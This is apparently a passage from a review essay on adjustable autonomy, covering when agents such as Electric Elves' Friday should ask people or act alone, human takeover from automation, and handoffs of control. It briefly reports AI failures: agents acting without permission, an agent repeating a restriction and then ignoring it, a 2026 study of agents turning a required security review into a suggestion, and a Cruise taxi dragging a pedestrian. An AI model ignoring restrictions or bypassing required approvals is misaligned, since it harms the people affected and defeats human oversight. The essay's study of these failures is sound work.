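When replies average five minutes, 86% arrive during the free period, so the team usually gets the better decision. When they average an hour, only 15% arrive in time, and asking helps only slightly. If interrupting the owner carries a penalty of 1, the value of asking drops to 5.61 with the slower replies, so the agent should act alone, and to 8.46 with the faster ones, so it should still ask. The owner is equally skilled in both cases, so a rule based only on skill and the interruption penalty would treat the two cases identically.

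Suppose the agent has heard nothing after 10 minutes and can postpone the meeting for a penalty of 1, which gives it another 10 minutes to wait without further penalty. If it still gets no reply, it acts. The table shows how this plan changes the value of asking.

| Average reply time | Change in value |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.02 |
| 5 minutes | +0.33 |
| 10 minutes | +0.56 |
| 20 minutes | +0.35 |
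| 60 minutes | −0.33 |

Postponing to wait for a reply helps most when the person responds at a moderate speed. Very fast responders have almost always answered before the agent needs more time. Very slow responders probably won't answer in the extra 10 minutes either, so the agent accepts the drawbacks of postponing and usually gets no answer.

The paper gives two versions of the formula for a decision made after a postponement, and anyone rebuilding the model should know that the delay terms have opposite signs in them. The version in the table of equations is the consistent one, because it subtracts the cost of waiting both before and after the postponement. In the example, a reply in minute 25 comes five minutes after the extended free period ends. The cost of waiting is then 10 and the cost of the postponement is 1, so the reply is worth −1. The version in the running text makes it worth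 19 because it adds the cost of waiting instead of subtracting it.

### When to stop, and when not to

Scerri and colleagues proved three general lemmas about these strategies. According to one, an agent should plan to take a decision back from a person if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer would outweigh the benefit of the person's better judgement.

An agent that was right to ask should therefore keep waiting for ever if the chance of a reply stays constant and each minute of waiting loses the team no more than the last. Suppose waiting instead loses the team 0.5 a minute from the start, and replies take five minutes on average. Each extra minute then has roughly a one-in-five chance of improving the decision by 4, which is worth about 0.8, more than the 0.5 lost by waiting. After half an hour without a reply the team has lost 15, but acting won't recover that, and another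 minute of waiting is still worth more than it loses. In the original example the agent should stop after 10 minutes because the loss from waiting jumps from nothing to 2 a minute, which is more than another minute is worth.

The argument is correct, but it assumes that the agent learns nothing from silence, which is rarely true when it is waiting for a person. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the owner is at their desk, where replies take five minutes on average, and a 10% chance that they have gone home and won't reply. After 30 minutes without an answer, the chance that they are at their desk has fallen to about 2%. If the agent loses 0.5 for each minute it waits, it should give up after about eight and a half minutes. Electric Elves partly dealt with this by tracking where people were and changing the expected reply time when they moved.

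According to another lemma, postponing to gain time is worthwhile when it reduces the expected wait cost by more than the penalty for postponing. The remaining lemma shows that for any number of postponements, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best, so no designer can fix the right number for every case. In practice, each delay annoys people more than the one before, and the researchers gave Friday an infinite penalty for postponing a meeting a fourth time.

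Together, the lemmas imply that no single strategy is best in every situation. Simply asking a person and waiting for an answer can be right, even in a large team, if the delay does little enough harm.

### Seven months of meetings

Friday had to change its strategy as its owner moved around and the meeting came closer. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that lists every situation the agent might be in, the probable results of each action there, and a reward for each result. Software uses this model to find the best action in every situation. A single meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time, the owner's location and the number of earlier postponements. For one kind of meeting, the resulting plan was to ask the owner, wait for a while, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

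Scerri and colleagues also used approximate figures from the office to calculate the value of the simpler strategies. A few of the results follow.

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, owner takes an active part and is in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, owner takes an active part but is away from the department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
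| Large meeting, owner takes a passive part and is away from the department | 14.6 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The largest losses are absurdly large because the researchers assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which makes a very late reply ruinous. The other columns are more informative. When the owner is in the office, asking is far better than acting alone, and postponing to gain time makes little difference. When the meeting is large and the owner is absent, asking gains nothing and postponing does harm.

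Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most owners had about half of their meetings delayed (counting cancellations of regular meetings), and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without help. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research presentations, in which each Friday could report whether its owner was able and willing to speak. Software chose the speaker in five auctions, and people decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

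After the change, the agents never repeated any of the four kinds of serious mistake. Their remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members also sent very few emails to announce delays. This is good evidence that the new method was better than a fixed limit, but much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. The researchers were among the users, they changed the whole decision method at once, and they admit that users' subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one.

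People adapted to the agents too. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the system continually posted their location on a web page. The retrospective *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) explains that the researchers designed the project to investigate how software agents coordinate with one another. They had not planned to study autonomy, privacy or social norms, but they drew lessons about all three.

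In the auctions, the agent's best strategy was nearly always to give the human leader some time and then choose for itself, because bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern and waiting was about equally harmful for each of a group's meetings. The researchers later replaced the planning software for auctions with three lines of code. When run on the records of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other. A team whose circumstances rarely change may need only a well-chosen time limit.

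### What the simulations add

Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to test whether longer strategies matter outside one office. One agent in each team could always answer instantly but made the worst decisions. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. Leaving the decision with the most capable member was usually best when the harm from waiting grew very slowly. When it grew quickly, the best plan was generally to give that member a brief chance and then act. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes.

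As the researchers raised the penalty for changing a meeting in a simulation of Friday's own decisions, Friday asked its owner more often at first, then less often. When the penalty is low, a mistake hardly matters, so Friday can act alone. When it is very high, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't change the meeting. It needs its owner's judgement most in the middle. Raising the value placed on colleagues' time had a similar effect, but at the high end Friday stopped asking because waiting for a reply would waste too much of that time, even though its own decision might be poor.

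Small errors in the estimated penalties for postponing or waiting made little difference to Friday's behaviour near the settings the researchers used. But changing the value assigned to holding the meeting without the owner altered its behaviour abruptly over much of that value's range. An agent in another office could therefore behave very differently if somebody slightly misjudged that value.

An earlier experiment by Goodrich and colleagues gives the model some outside support. They tested four ways of controlling a robot while its operator paid it less and less attention, and performance fell less for robots with more autonomy. Scerri and colleagues represented each control method as a strategy in the model and obtained curves of roughly the same shape. However, they already knew the experimental result, so this was a weaker test than predicting it in advance.

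### Limits that users set

Friday's owners knew things that its designers didn't, but few people can express what they know as probabilities and rewards. The researchers gave them a simpler tool for stating what Friday must or must not do. Some owners barred it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Another rule required Friday to ask its owner instead of acting alone if a meeting was five minutes away and it had already told colleagues whether the owner was coming.

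The planning software applies such rules before it considers expected utility, so no gain in convenience can justify breaking one. If a user's rules leave Friday with no permitted action in some situation, Friday has to avoid any earlier action that might lead to that situation. When a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, and the software can warn the user.

Scerri and colleagues proved that their method finds a plan that obeys every rule whenever such a plan exists. However, the proof applies only to the agent's model of the world. A rule about a meeting's time is fairly secure because the agent has the calendar, but a rule that depends on whether the agent's owner is in the building can still fail if the location data are wrong.

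The researchers combined the ten different rules that users had written, which eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations and reduced planning time by 28%. No single user was able or willing to write ten rules, and even with all ten, Friday still had many choices to make. The rules were therefore useful as boundaries but couldn't replace the calculation. Mirsky and colleagues propose similar boundaries for agents built on language models, with users limiting the tools, resources and scope of a task without having to specify every action.

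### Do the assumptions hold for language-model agents?

Friday made a few kinds of decision repeatedly, so its designers could estimate how often it was wrong. A language-model agent may have to book a flight, rewrite a contract and delete old files in the same afternoon. It often has no record of how it performed on similar tasks, and its confidence may be a poor substitute. In the example where replies take an hour on average, asking and waiting 10 minutes is worth 0.61 more than acting alone. If the agent thinks its decision is worth 9 when it is really worth 6, it will estimate that gain at only 0.15. If interrupting the person takes 0.5 off the gain, the agent would then wrongly decide not to ask.

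Whether anyone can undo an action matters just as much. The agent's 6 might be the average of a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 30. Suppose the owner can easily correct any mistake, so that it ends up worth 8. Acting immediately is then worth 9.8. Even if replies take five minutes on average, asking first and waiting up to 10 minutes raises this only to 9.97, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption loses more than about 0.17. Scerri and colleagues mentioned letting the agent decide and the user reverse the decision, but left this for future work. The owner has to notice the mistakes, though. If they notice only half, acting immediately is worth 7.9 and asking first is worth 9.7, so the agent should ask unless the interruption loses more than about 1.8.

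With irreversible actions, the last step of the strategy becomes critical. Suppose that a mistake loses 300 because the agent deletes the only copy of something. Asking for 10 minutes and then acting is worth 5.8. Asking for 10 minutes and then leaving the files alone is worth 8.6, assuming that doing nothing has a value of zero. "Decide alone" is a reasonable ending for a strategy about postponing a meeting, but for dangerous actions Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, is often a better one. (An agent also has to make sure that the action isn't already under way when the answer arrives, a possibility that Mirsky and colleagues raise.)

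The most doubtful assumption, made in Electric Elves, is that any reply from an owner is correct. This was sensible when the question was whether the owner would be 15 minutes late, but it is much less so when an agent asks someone to approve a long series of technical steps. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated approval requests can burden people, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

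Suppose some owners approve requests without looking at them. Their approval adds nothing to the agent's own decision, so it is worth 6 instead of 10. With replies averaging five minutes and an interruption cost of 1, asking stops being worthwhile once about 71% of replies are unread approvals. The agent may not detect this, because people who don't read a request can answer it sooner. If the average reply time falls to one minute, the model's estimate of the value of asking rises from 9.46 to almost 10, even though the true value may have dropped to 6. The agent then has a reason to ask more often, which could make people read even less. A designer who uses the model has to measure the quality of replies as well as their speed, perhaps by checking whether people reject proposals that contain an obvious error.

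Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. By that standard, a quick approval is evidence of oversight only if the person could have recognised a failure.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Recent research has concentrated on an earlier step, working out whether an answer would change anything. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, then subtracts the effort of answering. The idea goes back to decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. It improves on the common practice of having the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level.

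Suppose an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want a morning or an evening flight. If the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one 2, guessing is worth 6 on average, so an answer is worth up to 4. If the user doesn't much mind and the wrong flight is still worth 9, an answer is worth only 0.5. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but a question is clearly worth the interruption only in the first.

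Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when each question carried a high penalty. It is also more practical, because nobody has to find a new confidence threshold for each task. But it still needs estimates of how much the user values different outcomes, which the agent often doesn't know.

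*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test of whether agents can find the few facts that matter. The agent receives a brief and some records, while a simulated operator has that day's notes, which the agent can't see. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate the regret for every hidden fact, the loss that can result if the agent never learns it. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent can't simply ask for everything. The test also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, as a check on agents that ask indiscriminately. If the operator rejects a plan, the agent may revise it up to twice, but the test reports the final plan separately so that corrections don't hide a failure to ask.

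The number of questions an agent asks is a crude measure of how much trouble it causes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets agents a budget of interruptions and adds penalties for demanding or avoidable requests. A language model scores each question's expected usefulness from 0 to 10. A question that scores 8 adds 0.2 to the total penalty, and one that scores 2 adds 0.8. The researchers fixed these weights before collecting any human judgements, so they could use those judgements to test the measure. A budget like this prevents an agent from treating each interruption as trivial, but it has to allow for emergencies after the agent has used it up.

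An agent also has to decide when to ask. Horvitz found that people who opened a long email wanted more time to read it before accepting help with their calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help when the message was longer. Other interruption research shows that people need time to get back to what they were doing after a badly timed question. An agent that asks late may have to redo work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measures how timing affects the value of an answer by supplying clarifications at chosen points in long tasks. It notes that theories of asking all predict such an effect, but that none of the recent methods it reviews had measured it.

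Asking also becomes harder when several agents need the same person. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision separately, but acknowledged that a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) addresses this problem with policies for when each agent should search for information, work or ask, and which of the waiting questions the person should answer.

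In one set of tasks, each agent has to find the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver by a deadline its user hasn't mentioned. It can search six documents for the deadline or ask. While it waits for a reply, it can identify the current quotes and calculate the full cost of buying from each supplier. Waiting therefore wastes less time than it did for Friday's colleagues in the meeting room, because some of the work doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers compare their policy with simpler ones, including always asking, or searching once and then asking, and they vary when the person is available. But the person is simulated by a script that always gives the true deadline, so these tests also rely on the old assumption that every reply is correct.

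## Can a person take over in time?

An office agent can postpone a meeting while it waits for its owner to answer, but a car on a motorway has to keep steering while its driver puts down a phone. The driver then has to take control of a moving car, often just after something has gone wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explained why people are likely to be bad at taking over from automation. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including the rare emergencies. But the routine work kept the operator practised and informed. Bainbridge argued that automation therefore leaves people with a job that requires the practice and knowledge that come only from already being in control.

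### What the operator loses

One loss is awareness of the situation, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing and will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

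Taking over also requires skill. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots the target, then overcorrects. Bainbridge argued that experts who only watch drift back towards the novice's level. They may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

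Later evidence suggests that some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

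Skill may also fade among people who use newer kinds of AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the drop.

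The third loss is vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, though people can copy numbers without taking them in.

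Even a fully alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because it processes more information than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Experiments on being out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People are "out of the loop" when they watch a task without taking part in it. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision, and had to continue without it after it failed. Poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control participants had kept considerably affected how much awareness they lost. The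 researchers concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar comparison among professionals. Twelve pilots in a flight simulation tracked a target path, monitored for signals and attacked targets. The computer helped only with the attacks. Under full automation it found and identified the target and released the weapon, while under partial automation the pilot controlled the release. Tracking was least accurate when the pilots did everything themselves, so the automation freed some of their attention. But they responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full.

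More automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation), base it on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how results changed with that ranking, on a scale from −1 (consistently fell) to +1 (consistently rose).

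| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These scores measure how consistent the direction was, not the size of the effect in seconds or errors. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber's experiment with 30 people, was one of the two in which it rose. It also found almost no relationship between the degree of automation and recovery after a failure.

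The trade-off looked steepest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the recovery score was −0.90. This fits the explanation that people stay informed by making choices, but the figure apparently comes from only two experiments, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

A higher degree of automation can be safer overall even if people recover from a smaller share of its failures. Suppose that in a million hours of routine operation, a partly automated system has two accidents and a fully automated one has one. People recover from 90% of the partly automated system's failures, but only 60% of the fully automated system's. If each system fails five times in those million hours, the totals are 2.5 accidents for partial automation and 3 for full automation. If each fails only once, the totals are 2.1 and 1.4, so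 full automation is safer.

A harder objection is that most participants in the meta-analysis were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant's control room. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. Their awareness rose with automation, and the researchers did not observe the expected drop in performance when something failed.

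Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed, not the computer aid. A working aid could reasonably be expected to help with a failed valve. The experiment measured awareness by having operators say which readings were important, which is different from knowing whether a valve is open at that moment. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces remains open, which seems right. Neither the nuclear experiment nor the student experiments are good evidence about whether operators can take over when an aid fails.

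Neither kind of experiment covers every way automation fails. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach to Amsterdam. The throttle was working as designed but on bad information, and the crew noticed the falling speed too late. An experiment in which an aid switches off is an easier test, because the person knows that it has stopped.

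The effect still appears in recent laboratory work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used a simulated air traffic control task in which software sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Participants resolved the missed conflicts faster when they had been working with the lower degree of automation.

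### From the alarm to stable steering

A driver might be reading messages on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. If the car detects that roadworks have closed its lane ahead, it sounds an alarm. The driver looks up, puts down the phone and takes hold of the wheel. A camera and a sensor in the wheel can detect these actions. The driver also has to work out why the alarm sounded, find the vehicles alongside, and choose between braking and changing lanes, but neither device can observe this step directly. Finally, the driver has to steer steadily again.

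Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the first deliberate braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, doing another visual task, or facing their first takeover of the experiment. They also took longer without a sound or vibration to alert them.

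Takeovers were faster in urgent situations, so the 2.7-second figure partly reflects how little time the experimenters gave people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers without that urgency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those who had been reading were generally slower, with more varied times. A design that allowed only enough time for the average driver would give many others too little.

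Drivers also first touch the brake well before they have fully taken over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their lane position. *Under pressure* (2023), a simulator experiment in which ransomware or a failed screen disrupted an automated car, found that steering varied more after drivers resumed control. However, it compared their steering with that of the automated system, which may simply steer more smoothly than people do. All but one of the drivers who resumed control handled their speed safely.

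Drivers who have their hands on the wheel may still not understand when they need to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car steered itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the car's limits. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had apparently expected the car to deal with it and didn't realise that they had to act.

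### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep to their lane without continuous supervision on motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Manufacturers have approached the higher limit gradually. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, reached 95 km/h in Germany in 2025.

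A transition demand is the car's request for the driver to take over. If the car knows in advance that the driver will need to take over, such as at the driver's motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. If the need is unexpected, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must keep driving in the meantime, though it may slow down. Within four seconds of making the demand, it must intensify the warning and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

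If the driver still doesn't take over, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take control during this manoeuvre. If the car or its driving system fails severely, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

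Given these distances, an alarm can do little about a sudden obstacle. The distances are calculated for a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that limit, and are rounded to the nearest 10 metres.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 30 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 260 m | 90 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

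If a car at 130 km/h first detects a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead, it has to brake or steer by itself, because there isn't time to give the driver ten seconds and then brake gently. The regulation requires it to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The transition demand is for problems the car can keep under control while the driver recovers.

The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. It must detect at least two separate signs in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it makes a transition demand. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road, before it treats this as a takeover. This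 is a sensible guard against someone grabbing the wheel while still looking at a phone, but many of the drivers who crashed on the test track would have passed the check.

### Which remedies help

An earlier warning gives people time to understand. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers could respond within a few seconds in both cases, but those with less time braked more often and made fewer checks of their blind spots. Merat and colleagues found that steering was steadier when the handover came at a regular, predictable time than when it depended on how long drivers had looked away. The difficulty is that the car has to foresee the problem. That is easy for a motorway exit, and impossible for a sensor that breaks without warning. (The information that accompanies the alarm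 also affects how quickly a driver understands the situation.)

Periodic practice helps operators keep their skills, and Bainbridge suggested giving them hands-on control for a short part of each shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that practising the controls alone is not enough. A pilot who flies by hand while following the computer's map gets little practice at keeping track of the aircraft's position. Practice also does not give a driver current information, such as what is in the next lane.

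Monitoring drivers can keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, as the test-track experiment showed, but there is weaker evidence that it keeps their minds on the task. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes a mixed literature in which some studies found many more glances away from the road with partial automation. Monitoring may be more useful if the agent changes what it does in response. *Teaming with Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined studies of adaptive automation, which moves work between people and agents during a task, and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Those studies covered industrial work in general, so they do not establish that monitoring helps a driver take over in a few seconds.

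Designers can also leave some of the thinking to the person throughout the task. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control by pairing conflict-detection software with a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. The highlighting could help if it still worked when the detection software failed. When both failed, participants were worse at noticing, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. People can therefore stop checking a simple backup too, which is especially risky if both systems rely on the same broken sensor.

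The remaining remedy is to design the agent so that nobody has to take over urgently. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and held that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. This is the only remedy here that still works if the driver is asleep. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, insist that people should keep the power to make critical decisions however capable agents become. The remedy is compatible with that, because a driver can keep the right to overrule the car without being its only protection against a crash.

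But stopping is not always safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The agent also has to understand the situation well enough to choose the right manoeuvre. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over when staying still would have been safer, dragging her about six metres.

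If the car can stop safely, the person does not have to take over in an emergency. The driver, or a remote helper if the car has no driver, can take a minute to look around and work out why it stopped before deciding to move it. This gives them some of the time that the operators Bainbridge described used to give themselves before a shift.

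## What has to pass along with control?

Even with a minute to look around, a driver taking over from an automated car can see the road but not why the car stopped or what it was about to do next. Anyone who takes over a task partway through needs information that the controls and the surroundings don't provide, and so does an agent that takes over from a person or another agent.

### The steps of a handoff

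Suppose the survey drone in the disaster area needs a responder to steer it through a gap between two buildings. A complete handoff might go like this.

| Step | In the drone survey |
|---|---|
| Offer | The drone asks a particular responder to take over the steering |
| Acceptance | The responder agrees, or refuses and leaves the drone hovering |
| Goal | Engineers need a photograph of the rear wall to judge whether it will hold |
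| Current state | The drone is two metres from the wall in gusty wind, with nine minutes of battery left |
| Commitments | A medical team expects the pictures by three o'clock |
| Risks and limits | Dust has made one sensor unreliable, and the drone must stay out of the courtyard until a helicopter has left |
| Confirmation | The responder repeats the restriction and says that they have the steering, and the display shows the same |

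Acceptance and confirmation are separate steps because the responder may agree to help while still climbing out of a truck. The drone should keep control until the responder confirms, so that control passes at a single moment. Otherwise, both of them may steer for a few seconds, or neither may. For this reason, flying instructors teach a three-part exchange in which the pilot giving up the controls says so, the other pilot says they have them, and the first pilot confirms.

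The handover also has to make clear to both sides which functions are not being transferred. Here the responder takes over steering, but the drone still controls its camera and turns back when its battery runs low. Handing back the steering requires the same care. If the responder switched off collision avoidance to get through the gap, the software has to register that it is off before flying on alone.

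When a driver must take over a car within ten seconds, there isn't time for seven steps, so the driver needs most of the information before the alarm sounds. But when ice built up on a wing, some autopilots corrected for the uneven lift without alerting the crew, who discovered the problem only as the autopilot neared the limit of what it could correct. The crew then had to take over an aircraft that was already hard to handle.

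### Common ground and mode confusion

People who work together rely on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Sending information establishes common ground only if the sender also gets some sign that the other person has taken it in. During one army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. Confirming every detail this way would leave a team little time for anything else, so it makes sense to confirm only changes that affect what the other person should do.

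The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 shows what can happen when nobody confirms such a change. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying it selected an automatic mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode where it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The pilot believed that it still did. The speed fell to about 103 knots, well below the target of 137, and the aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

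This is mode confusion, in which a person believes an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. Control of the speed had in effect passed from the throttle to the pilot without an offer or an acceptance, so for a while nobody was controlling the speed. The cockpit display showed the word "hold", but none of the three pilots noticed the change. A display like this can show that control has passed, but not whether anyone has accepted it.

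### Structured handoffs in hospitals

The best evidence that a fixed procedure helps comes from handoffs between doctors. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, where residents (doctors in specialist training) passed patients to one another at the end of a shift. The I-PASS programme gave them a fixed order to follow: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

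The researchers measured errors across 10,740 admissions, spanning six months before the programme and the same six calendar months after it.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last row is a useful check because better handoffs shouldn't affect unpreventable harm. The small change in that row could easily be due to chance. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

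However, the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. At one hospital the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall rate would have fallen by 17% instead of 23%. The programme also included a two-hour workshop, practice sessions, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the fixed order.

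Later work extended the programme to other specialties. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) covered 32 hospitals, where reported handoff-related adverse events fell by nearly 50%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). But better handoffs don't always measurably improve outcomes for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of nine measures of handoff quality were still better 18 months later, but readmissions did not change by a statistically significant amount.

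The contents of an I-PASS handoff suit mixed teams well, since a responder taking over a drone also needs to know how serious the situation is, what remains to be done and what might go wrong. The benefit is much less likely to be as large, because the residents had similar training, knew when the shift would end and could ask each other questions. A doctor also has to understand the main points to summarise them, whereas an agent may repeat a restriction accurately and then ignore it, so repetition by an agent is weaker evidence that the handoff worked.

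### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this failure in handoffs between language-model agents. In one of its office tasks, somebody wants to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has given approval. A reviewing agent with all the information correctly reports that the missing approval blocks the action. A model then writes a handoff, and a third agent, which sees the handoff but not the full policy, decides what to do.

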